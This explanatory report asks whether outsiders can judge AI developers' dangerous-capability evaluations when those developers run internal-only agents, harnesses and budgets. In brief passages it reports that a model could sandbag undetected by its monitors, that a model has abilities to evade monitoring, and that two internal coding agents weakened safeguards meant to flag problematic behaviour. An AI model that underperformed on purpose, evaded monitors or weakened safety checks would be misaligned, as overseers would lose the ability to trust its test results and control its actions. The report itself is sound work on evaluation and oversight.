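# Internal-only agents at AI developers and whether outsiders can check the strength of dangerous-capability tests

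## Capability tests and the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as attacking well-defended computer systems, helping someone build a biological weapon or automating AI research. The large AI developers run these tests on their most advanced models and publish results in a system card, a document released with the model that reports its tests and safeguards. If the model does badly enough on a test, the developer can argue that it needs no special protection in that area because it could not do the damage anyway.

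The argument that a model cannot do something dangerous depends on how hard the developer tried to get a good performance out of it. A test score reflects both the model and the software around it, and developers build some of that software only for their own staff, as part of research and engineering agents they do not sell. Outsiders can usually see the score, but they mostly cannot compare the software used in the test with what the developer uses in-house.

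### The model and its harness

A large language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. It divides the harness into seven parts: the loop that repeatedly calls the model, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the permission rules, the code for starting further agents, and the means of adding extensions. The smallest harness in the study has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, a command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools.

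In a worked example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. The harness sends the model this request and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the result, three failures, to the text for the next call. The model then outputs requests to read two files, and the harness fetches their contents. Next, the model outputs an edit and a request to run the tests again. The harness changes the file on disk and runs the tests, and all three pass. Finally, the model outputs a sentence of plain text with no tool request, which ends the loop. If the tests had failed again, the harness would have included the new error messages in another call, and the model could have tried again.

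Much of an agent's apparent persistence therefore comes from its harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex resends the earlier conversation and tool results with every call because the requests are stateless. A task with hundreds of tool calls can exceed the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. Claude Code does something similar, and Anthropic warns users that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the summary. An agent can therefore fail a long task because its harness dropped a detail it needed.

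The harness also enforces the budget, which limits the tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), time, attempts and money that an agent may spend. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two turns would have ended the run after the model read the files but before it made the edit. A tester who looked only at the outcome would have recorded that the model could not fix the bug, even though its ability was unchanged.

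Many researchers write "scaffold" where others write "harness". Some use "scaffold" for the prompts and tool lists that a developer assembles in advance, and "harness" for the software that runs them. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), this distinction does not hold in practice, because the harness keeps rebuilding those prompts and lists as it runs. In an older use, which *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces to classic machine learning, a harness is the software that administers a test. Barbaste and colleagues separate the two senses of "harness" by what the software wraps. An evaluation harness wraps an agent to run it on tasks. An agent harness wraps a model to make it act, and is the one that can make a capable model look weak.

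### From a test score to a safety claim

Developers write down in advance which abilities would worry them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists safety policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These policies center on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to give people with a basic technical background significant help making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

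Nobody can safely test directly whether a model can do something dangerous, so testers use proxy tasks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through the steps for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with a scenario in which a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. As a proxy, they pick exercises that require breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden string of characters. They then set a threshold, the score at which the non-expert, with the model's help, would perform like a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer concludes that it cannot give the non-expert that much help. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this method, for instance that the exercises may be poor stand-ins for a real attack, and that a company in a hurry to release has a reason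 to choose tasks that its model does badly on.

This chain ends in an inability claim, which Goemans and colleagues define as the claim that a system is "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". *Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates the idea with a robber and a diamond. If the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. If he is in jail, the diamond is safe only as long as the jail holds him, and if he is free but honest, its safety depends on his character. An inability claim is like the first case, and it is the simplest of the three to defend because it doesn't depend on trusting the guards or the robber.

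*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability claims early and lose the ability to make them as models improved. This has now happened at OpenAI in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety policy. The following month, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concluded that the new model had reached that level, so OpenAI's case for releasing it had to rest on safeguards.

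Developers still make inability claims about the automation of AI research. OpenAI states in the same card that Astra "does not reach our High threshold" for AI self-improvement. Part of the evidence is a test built on 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, below the score that OpenAI treats as indicating High capability. In July 2026, Anthropic similarly judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research and was not close to substituting for its research staff.

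### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test, by improving the harness, raising the budget, rewording the prompts or training the model further. Under-elicitation means that the model performed worse than it could have with more of that work.

A single test in which a model reaches the threshold score shows that it can reach the threshold. A claim of inability requires the model to score below the threshold with every harness and budget that anyone relevant might use, and each test covers only one combination. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in a benchmark, and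 71% after another team gave it a new harness. OpenAI accepts that its own tests have this limit, and warns in the Astra card that other scaffolding, longer runs or further training could bring out more capability than its testers saw.

A model's success on a dangerous-capability test is easier to check than a failure, because people can inspect how the model succeeded. OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser with the standard Codex harness, web access and up to 64 subagents (further agents that take on parts of the job). It had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they told Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also scored 100% on a public benchmark of known browser-engine flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated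 because it caught the model recalling an old vulnerability instead of exploiting the intended one. In both cases, people could examine what the model had done and resolve the doubt, or at least identify it. After a failure, they can't tell from the record whether a harness that nobody tried would have worked.

Irregular, an outside security lab, also tested Astra, in sealed environments without access to the public internet. It found serious flaws in real products but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The targets and conditions differed from OpenAI's, so the two results do not conflict, and nothing suggests that Irregular did its work badly. But someone who had only Irregular's result might reasonably, though wrongly, have placed Astra below the Critical level, which concerns hardened systems.

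Refusals can also be mistaken for inability. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, well under the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as its threshold. But Astra had declined to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90.00% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. The adjusted score is an upper limit and doesn't prove ability, but it means the raw score doesn't show that Astra's knowledge is below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep versions of their models with weaker safety training for such tests.

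A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues treated this as hypothetical and thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing. This is evidence only of what Astra can do, because OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors in those tests.

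Goemans and colleagues advise testers to keep revising the prompts, the harness and the training until the model stops failing for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement. *Safety Cases* recommends training the model on human demonstrations of the task to see whether the ability appears quickly. It also acknowledges that testers will probably not find the best harness for a given task, so it asks for a margin of safety in which the model fails easier versions of the task as well. The size of that margin varies considerably between claims. Anthropic described Opus 5 as not close to replacing its researchers. It judged that Claude Mythos 5, another 2026 model, fell short of the threshold for helping to make novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A better harness would therefore be far more likely to overturn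 the Mythos 5 claim than the Opus 5 claim.

How much elicitation is enough depends on whose use of the model is the concern. For misuse, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that testers match what realistic attackers could achieve with their resources. Barnett and Thiergart accept that standard in principle but doubt that current tests meet it. They add that it offers no assurance about an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found. The developer's own staff, working with the developer's own tools, are best placed to elicit a model's ability to automate AI research.

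### Who has to judge the claim

Three kinds of outsider have to decide what a reported failure is worth.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Astra's included Irregular, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and UK AISI, a British government institute. An evaluator has to decide whether its own failure to find a capability is evidence that the model lacks it, and whether to vouch for the developer's result. Sometimes it should decline to make these judgements. UK AISI examined whether Astra could escape monitoring, but ran short of time and did not complete its tests of the model as an agent. It reported that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitors, and made no claim about how well monitors work on it overall.

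A regulator has to decide whether a developer may go ahead, and on what conditions. *Safety Cases* suggests that regulators put advanced AI systems "on trial", with independent experts arguing that a system is dangerous while its developer argues that it is safe. It also proposes that auditors keep checking after approval and revoke the approval if new evidence undermines the original argument. A new harness could be such evidence. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones, and suggests that developers might treat results as valid for a limited time. To act on this, a regulator has to know when better tools exist.

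Customers, journalists, legislators and outside researchers who read a system card cannot run the test or question the people who did, and they have to decide how much to believe a sentence like the one about Astra and self-improvement. For the browser attack, OpenAI gives the harness, the number of subagents and the hours. Its written account of the debugging test describes the bugs and gives the score, but doesn't specify the harness or the budget.

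Goemans and colleagues advise evaluators to keep up with the best elicitation methods by watching public leaderboards and code-sharing sites. They acknowledge that these sources always give an imperfect picture, because some actors have reasons to keep their improvements private. A developer that builds agents for its own researchers can easily have such reasons.

Developers have agents that outsiders cannot see. How, then, can outsiders tell whether a test was strong enough?

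## What counts as an internal-only agent

An internal-only agent is a combination of a model and a harness that a developer uses in-house and does not offer to outsiders in that form. A developer can sell both the model and the harness and still run a combination that no customer can buy. For example, OpenAI's staff do almost all their AI work in Codex, which OpenAI also sells, but their version may differ from a customer's in its model, the tools and documents attached to it, or the amount they may spend.

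Any of these differences could make the in-house agent stronger than the one in a published test. Outsiders can reproduce some of them by paying for commercially available services, but they cannot reproduce the others.

### Three kinds of internal-only agent

The simplest kind of internal-only agent is an unreleased model in a public harness, such as a new model that a developer's staff use in the same coding tool that customers have. Claude Mythos Preview may have been an example. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", but the statement does not specify which harness staff used.

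With an agent of this kind, an outsider can reproduce everything except the model. An evaluator can set up the harness, practise on an older model and run the test on the day the new one comes out. The evaluator can then test the same agent the developer's staff used, provided that the developer releases the same model, which it may not. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that the leading companies often use "helpful-only" models in-house, which they build to comply with any request. Customers get a version with refusal training. The helpful-only version therefore remains unreleased even after a model of the same name goes on sale, and an outsider with only the public version will meet refusals that the developer's researchers never see.

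The opposite case is a released model in an unreleased harness. The developer's staff use the same model that customers reach through the API (the interface through which outside programs send it requests), but run it with their own prompts, memory and control logic. Kwon and Casper describe in-house arrangements in which one AI system selects which others to use, or several work together with little human oversight. Staff with the right permissions can also rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task) and change which tools the model connects to.

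An outsider can build any of these devices. Multi-agent setups and long-term memory are not secret, and Barbaste and colleagues studied the source code of eleven coding agents. But the outsider doesn't know which combination the developer settled on after months of trial. If the model completes 60% of a set of tasks with an evaluator's harness, the evaluator can't tell whether the developer's own agent would complete 62% or 90%.

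The remaining kind is a shipped product that staff run with larger budgets or wider permissions than customers get, or with private tools. Codex at OpenAI is the best-documented example. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and outside academics, reports that in June 2026 Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT. The share was 63.3% for users at other organisations and 16.5% for individual users. OpenAI's workers face no limits on quantity, and they share a good deal of knowledge about "skills", which are reusable instructions for complex workflows.

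Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on the model's capability, people would use Codex in similar ways wherever the same model was available. They attribute the differences to context, including access to the relevant files and systems, workforce skills and managers' expectations. Their data measure how much people use Codex, so the data don't show that it succeeds more often inside OpenAI. But access to files and skilled users could also raise an agent's score in a test.

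Budget is the easiest staff advantage to copy when a product has shipped, because an outsider can buy more tokens unless the developer caps sales. Private tools are harder to copy because an evaluator without a description has to guess what they do. An evaluator who knew what a tool did could often write a substitute. A skill is only text, so publishing it would be enough to let outsiders use it.

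An outside evaluator can give an agent free run of the evaluator's own machines, but cannot give it access to the developer's private code or the power to launch training runs, both of which Kwon and Casper list as possible in-house permissions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A customer's agent would not normally have access to those safeguards.

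How much the missing permissions matter depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find bugs in research code can use code from outside the developer. But if the claim is that the model cannot automate research at OpenAI, OpenAI's code, computers and records are part of the task. A test without them may be easier or harder than the real task, by an unknown amount.

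These differences can also occur together. A developer might run an unreleased, helpful-only model with private tools and no spending limit. If the developer reported a striking result, outsiders could not tell how much of it came from the model and how much from the tools and spending.

### Exclusive access or privileged work

Writers on AI policy mostly discuss "internal deployment", a broader category than the internal-only agent, and they disagree about what it covers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" and define internal deployment by the work the model does.

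Stix and colleagues chose their definition because they expected companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems to themselves, possibly for as long as the systems were in service. They drew it from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks, although the passage they quote refers only to deployment "for use by the system's developer" and does not rule out access by others. Kwon and Casper's reason is visibility. When a company sells a system, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but a system that stays inside the company produces none of these signals.

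Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. They list AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure. They argue that for most concerns it doesn't matter whether customers can also use the model. Either way, the public has the same interest in knowing how much autonomy the model has inside the company and what controls are in place. They suggest calling models that only the developer has "unreleased models", and accept that these raise a separate problem because outsiders may find their capabilities especially hard to assess.

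A coding agent that a company both sells and uses to debug its training runs is a hard case for these definitions. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its research team "used Codex to monitor and debug the training run" for Codex releases. Under their definition, the model clearly counts because debugging a training run is machine learning engineering.

Under the exclusive definition, whether Codex counts as internal depends on what the "system" is. If the system is Codex the product, it falls outside the definition because it is not exclusive to OpenAI. But Stix and colleagues use "AI system" more broadly. In a footnote, they include prompts and retrieval databases (collections of documents from which a system looks up text) because these "strongly influence the capability profile" of a system. On this reading, Codex with OpenAI's private prompts and documents is a different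 system from the Codex on sale, and it counts as internal. Kwon and Casper seem to need the same reading, since their opening example of internal deployment is Claude Code, a product on general sale, set up to work with a company's private code.

The objection from Charnock and colleagues is strong against the narrow reading but much weaker against the wide one. It still matters in practice, because a company deciding what it must report could adopt the narrow reading in good faith and leave out its most heavily used agent. The wide reading also has a gap, since the footnote doesn't cover budgets or permissions. A copy of Codex that differed from the public one only in having an unlimited budget would probably not count as a separate system.

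The privileged-work definition has a different weakness for judging whether a published test was strong enough, because it applies to models. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose, among other things, how the capabilities of in-house models differ from those of public ones. A developer that ran its released model in a far better private harness could truthfully answer that the model was the same. The definition also covers cases where nothing is hidden, such as a Codex identical to the customer's that is fixing a training run.

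The table sets out how the definitions sort some typical arrangements, beside the notion of an internal-only agent.

| Arrangement | Exclusive access (Stix and colleagues) | Privileged work (Charnock and colleagues) | Internal-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model in a public harness, writing research code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreleased model that only drafts recruiting emails | Yes | No | Yes |
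| Released model in a private harness, running experiments | Yes, on the wide reading of "system" | Yes | Yes |
| Codex with private prompts and documents, debugging a training run | Yes, on the wide reading | Yes | Yes |
| Codex with a budget that customers cannot buy, debugging a training run | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Codex exactly as customers get it, debugging a training run | No | Yes | No |

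Charnock and colleagues' definition is better for deciding which agents need close supervision, because an agent with access to a training run can do damage whether or not customers have an identical one. For judging a test, the form of the agent matters more. An evaluator can buy the Codex in the last row and run it at full strength, so OpenAI's own use of it on training runs does not weaken a test that used the same setup.

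Even a clear definition can become hard to apply over time. Kwon and Casper point out that developers continuously change in-house systems by training them further and connecting them to other systems, without the version numbers and release dates that customers require. An internal tool may go on sale next month, or staff may have replaced it by then.

### What developers have said about in-house use

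OpenAI has published the most detail. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents across the research organisation were running for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Over the previous six months, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

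A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on November 18, 2026. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models.

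EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents between March and October, so the rise doesn't measure the change in capability alone. If researchers had learned to choose tasks that suit agents, the rate would have gone up even with no improvement in the agents. The figures would understate the improvement if researchers had started handing over harder work within each time band.

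Spending rose even faster than success. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September and about four times the mid-August figure. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. Emberson finds a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. These amounts are at list prices, which may differ from what the computing cost OpenAI, but they give outsiders a rough idea of what the same level of use would cost them. Ten evaluators working for three working weeks would need $360,000 worth of AI at the October median, or nearly $3.5 million at the 90th percentile. A government institute might be able to afford the smaller sum, but few nonprofits could afford the larger one.

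However, an evaluator who matched the total would not necessarily match the agent's budget for each task. The $2,400 is a daily figure for each researcher, and researchers often run several agents at once, so an evaluator can't tell from it how much an agent spent on any one task or set a fair budget for, say, a four-hour debugging problem.

A completion rate of 46% also doesn't show which models did the work, which tools they had, or whether they ran in the version of Codex that OpenAI sells. OpenAI's possible reasons for the rise in spending include changes to its agent harnesses, more activity, more expensive models and changes in how the models behave. The in-house harness may therefore have improved during the autumn, but the spending figures don't show what changed or how much it helped. The September post doesn't describe the harness either. OpenAI explains in the appendix that its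 measures miss some agent use because its researchers' tools are changing so quickly.

This makes even the contrast between 79% and 25% hard to interpret. The models may be better at watching a training run than at writing serving code, in which case an outside evaluator running a safety test should see the same weakness in serving code. Or OpenAI may have built its agents good tools for reading training logs and nothing comparable for writing serving code. An evaluator without those tools could then get a low score on monitoring and wrongly conclude that the model was bad at it.

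Access to the company's own systems does seem to matter. OpenAI's researchers report that agents are especially good at troubleshooting its internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments have noticed fewer people coming, and one team has stopped holding them. An agent can only do this work if it has access to the infrastructure. The evidence is anecdotal, but an outsider with the same model and an unlimited budget could not test this ability directly.

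Anthropic's statements are fewer and more general. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview's alignment before making the model widely available to its staff, and that it put the average productivity gain among staff who used the model at fourfold. Kwon and Casper cite remarks in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code and described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". These statements are good evidence that Anthropic relies on its models for privileged work, and that it did so with Mythos Preview before release, but they are poor evidence about the harness. Staff could have become four times as productive because of the model alone or because of the model combined with tools that Anthropic had built around it.

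Evaluators from the nonprofit METR have seen some in-house systems from inside the companies, but most outsiders can see only published figures, such as OpenAI's completion rates and Anthropic's fourfold gain. Neither figure separates the effect of the harness from that of the model, because OpenAI's rates compare one month with another and Anthropic's gain compares staff with and without the model. To separate the two, a developer would have to run the same tasks with the same model in both the in-house agent and the version that customers can buy.

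## What makes one evaluation harness stronger than another

The harness gap is the difference between a model's score in the developer's in-house agent and its score in the agent from the published test. To write it down, let s(m, h, b) be the success rate of model m on a fixed set of tasks, with harness h and budget b. If the published test used h and b, and the developer's staff use a harness H and a budget B, then:

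harness gap = s(m, H, B) − s(m, h, b)

A positive gap means that the published test understated what the staff's agent can do.

Nobody outside has measured how much the harness changes a real internal-only agent's score, but comparisons between public harnesses show how large the effect can be. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark team's own harness, and 78% in Claude Code. Correcting some grading errors raised the Claude Code score to 95%. An older model, Opus 4.1, scored higher in CORE-Agent (51%) than in Claude Code (about 42%).

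Part of a gap in scores may come from budget. An evaluator can measure that part by running the weaker harness with the larger budget. The rise from s(m, h, b) to s(m, h, B) comes from the budget, and the rest of the gap, from s(m, h, B) to s(m, H, B), comes from the harness. Higher spending can't explain the jump on CORE-Bench. The public leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a cost of $168.99 for the CORE-Agent run, while its page for *Claude Code* lists $87.16 for the run that scored 78%.

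### How the parts of a harness change a score

Tools determine what a model can do in one step. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept a harness's loop fixed and varied its other components across four models and 176 settings. One comparison gave models either separate tools for reading, searching and editing files or only a command line. The separate tools helped models that were poor at shell commands. Models that were good at shell commands worked well with the command line alone, and at much lower cost, because they could combine several operations in one call. A long list of private tools therefore doesn't necessarily make a developer's harness stronger. The tools have to let the model do something it could not easily do for itself.

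Context management determines what the model can still see late in a long task. In the most efficient version that Fan and colleagues tested, the harness replaces bulky old tool outputs with short stubs once the history passes a size limit. If the history still exceeds a second limit, the model summarizes the oldest events. The harness keeps the task description and the latest turns word for word. Most of the benefit came from keeping runs from ending when the context window overflowed, so it was greatest when the window was small.

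Compaction, the shortening of a run's history, is OpenAI's main example of a harness changing a safety-relevant result. OpenAI reports in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that GPT-5.5 does better on the company's cyber ranges when the harness uses compaction. A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to break into and move through, which can take a long chain of tool calls. OpenAI shows the comparison in a chart and doesn't state the size of the difference in the text, but concludes that a harness without compaction would under-elicit some models.

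In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction can hurt an agent's performance. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and interrupted a successful run partway through. One of twelve models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from the summary. It finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best compressor, Claude Opus 5. Some summaries left out completed work, which the agent then repeated until its budget ran out. Others presented a tentative finding as settled, so the agent stopped too early. The test was harsh because the agent got no more actions than the successful run had used. Still, two harnesses that both have compaction can differ considerably in how well it works.

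Retries and checks let an agent recover from mistakes. The harness that Fan and colleagues built checks for errors after each edit to a Python file and reminds the model to change course when it keeps making the same call. Leaving out even a small feature of this kind can lower an agent's score. Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that the coding harness OpenCode trailed two others by 8 to 9 points with the model Qwen3.8-27B. They link the gap to OpenCode's failure to continue responses that hit the output limit.

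Checking its work helps an agent most when it has something reliable to check against, such as the tests that usually come with software. On *SciWorkBench*, a benchmark of laboratory analysis tasks (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), agents tended to confirm that their code ran and their files existed, but often failed to check whether the result made scientific sense.

Running agents in parallel lets a harness try more approaches to a task. Triframe, one of METR's harnesses, has one copy of the model advise on strategy before each action, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Other harnesses give agents separate lines of work. The simplest arrangement is to make independent attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that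 succeeds on 5% of attempts would therefore have a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

OpenAI scores its cyber ranges this way. The GPT-5.5 system card counts a scenario as passed if any of 16 trials succeeds, and GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios. In UK AISI's tests, which the card also reports, the model solved the hardest short tasks 66.7% of the time on one attempt and 90.5% of the time within five. The formula predicts more than 99% within five attempts because it assumes that every task is equally hard. In practice, the model fails some tasks nearly every time, so more attempts at those tasks raise the score very little.

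Extra attempts also help less when nobody can tell which one worked. A hacker knows when an attack has succeeded, but an agent analyzing images may not know whether its answer is right. In *BIABench*, Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) gave agents microscope images to analyze and found that, without the true answer, neither the time spent nor a review of the agent's method separated correct runs from wrong ones. Another mild warning comes from *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of AI research tasks, which reports only marginal effects from a harness modified to manage parallel experiments better.

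The effect of budget is clearest in cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction. They solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a budget 25 times as large. If that trend continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's most expensive 50-million-token run cost just under $60, so one attempt at that size would cost at most about $1,500 at the same prices, less than the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI in October 2026.

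OpenAI's playbook cites a related result from AISI's cyber ranges, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance "by up to 59%". OpenAI does not specify whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. One AISI range is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. If an agent completed 10 steps with the smaller budget, a relative increase of 59% would take it to about 16 steps, while a rise of 59 percentage points would take it to about 29. The relative reading is more cautious because it always implies a smaller gain. Either way, performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the test did not show the most the models could do.

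These results may not carry over to other kinds of work. METR (2026) raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million on METR's own tasks, which mostly involve software, and the result barely changed.

Finally, a developer can train a model on the harness it will use, so that the model learns the harness's tool formats and habits as well as the task. *Orchard* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on one coding harness solved 53.5% to 57.9% of tasks in it, but only 19.0% to 28.0% in a different one. *DCAS* (2026) found the same pattern in open models across four harnesses. Every fine-tuned model got worse in at least one harness outside its training, and their base models varied less across harnesses. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a way to train for compaction too, by having the model practise writing its own summaries during tasks.

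The CORE-Bench team suspects a similar explanation for its own result, namely that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. The team was unsure, and suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might instead have begun to hold capable models back. If tuning is the explanation, outside evaluators could copy every tool and prompt in a private harness and still get a worse score from a public version of the model that had not been trained on that harness.

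### Stronger on which tasks

The success rate s is an average over a set of tasks, so one harness can only be stronger than another on a particular set, and the order can reverse on a different set. Zhang and colleagues ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on 98 scientific tasks. The table gives the Claude Code score minus the Codex score, in points out of 100.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry and materials | Physics |
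|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +9.16 | +19.76 | +14.88 |
| Kimi K3 | +4.56 | +9.49 | +5.40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −15.28 | −15.02 | −18.07 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | −5.12 | −10.57 | +4.99 |

With Seed2.1 Pro, Codex is the better harness for biology but the worse one for physics. Zhang and colleagues repeated few of their runs, so the differences of about 5 points could be due to chance. The gaps of 15 points or more, which favor one harness with GLM and the other with Gemini, are less likely to be.

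Even within biology, the harness that scores higher can differ between short and long tasks. LatchBio's *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks* reports that a harness called Pi beat Claude Code by 4.6 points on the company's short tasks but lost by 4.8 points on its long ones.

One harness could beat another on software tasks but do worse on biology tasks. Automatic error checks on code don't help an agent that has misread a microscope image. The effect of compaction also depends on the task. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agent finished 64.0% of coding tasks after an early interruption and 86.1% after a late one. For web searches, the figures were 52.9% after an early interruption and 34.6% after a late one. A coding agent's progress is partly saved in the files it has edited, but a searching agent's findings exist only in the conversation.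 A harness with poor compaction could therefore do well on a software benchmark and badly on a task that requires gathering evidence from many places.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows that changing the harness can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its total. An evaluator could therefore match the developer's overall score on a dangerous-capability evaluation and still miss an attack that the developer's agent can carry out. The comparison is informative only if the tasks closely resemble the threat.

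### Why many comparisons find little difference

Scores change so much between harnesses that some researchers consider almost any score uninterpretable unless the harness is known. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. But agents' results also vary from run to run in the same setup, and most comparisons of harnesses don't measure that variation.

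Liu and Han ran seven models in three public harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) and repeated runs of every model unchanged as a control. On 445 software tasks, their data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed about 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning the model with nothing changed. The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode did badly with Qwen3.8-27B but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks.

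*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion with three models, three harnesses and 642 tasks. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task itself. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

METR's test is the most relevant to outside evaluators. Some readers had doubted METR's results because it mostly uses two general-purpose harnesses, Triframe and the simpler ReAct, while developers had put much more work into theirs. METR therefore ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the length of the tasks they could complete with its results from the general-purpose harnesses. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat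 Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR noticed some odd behavior, such as GPT-5 in Codex offering further help to a user who did not exist. It suggests that the developers' harnesses may do less well on its tasks because people usually supervise them, whereas the tasks run with no one present.

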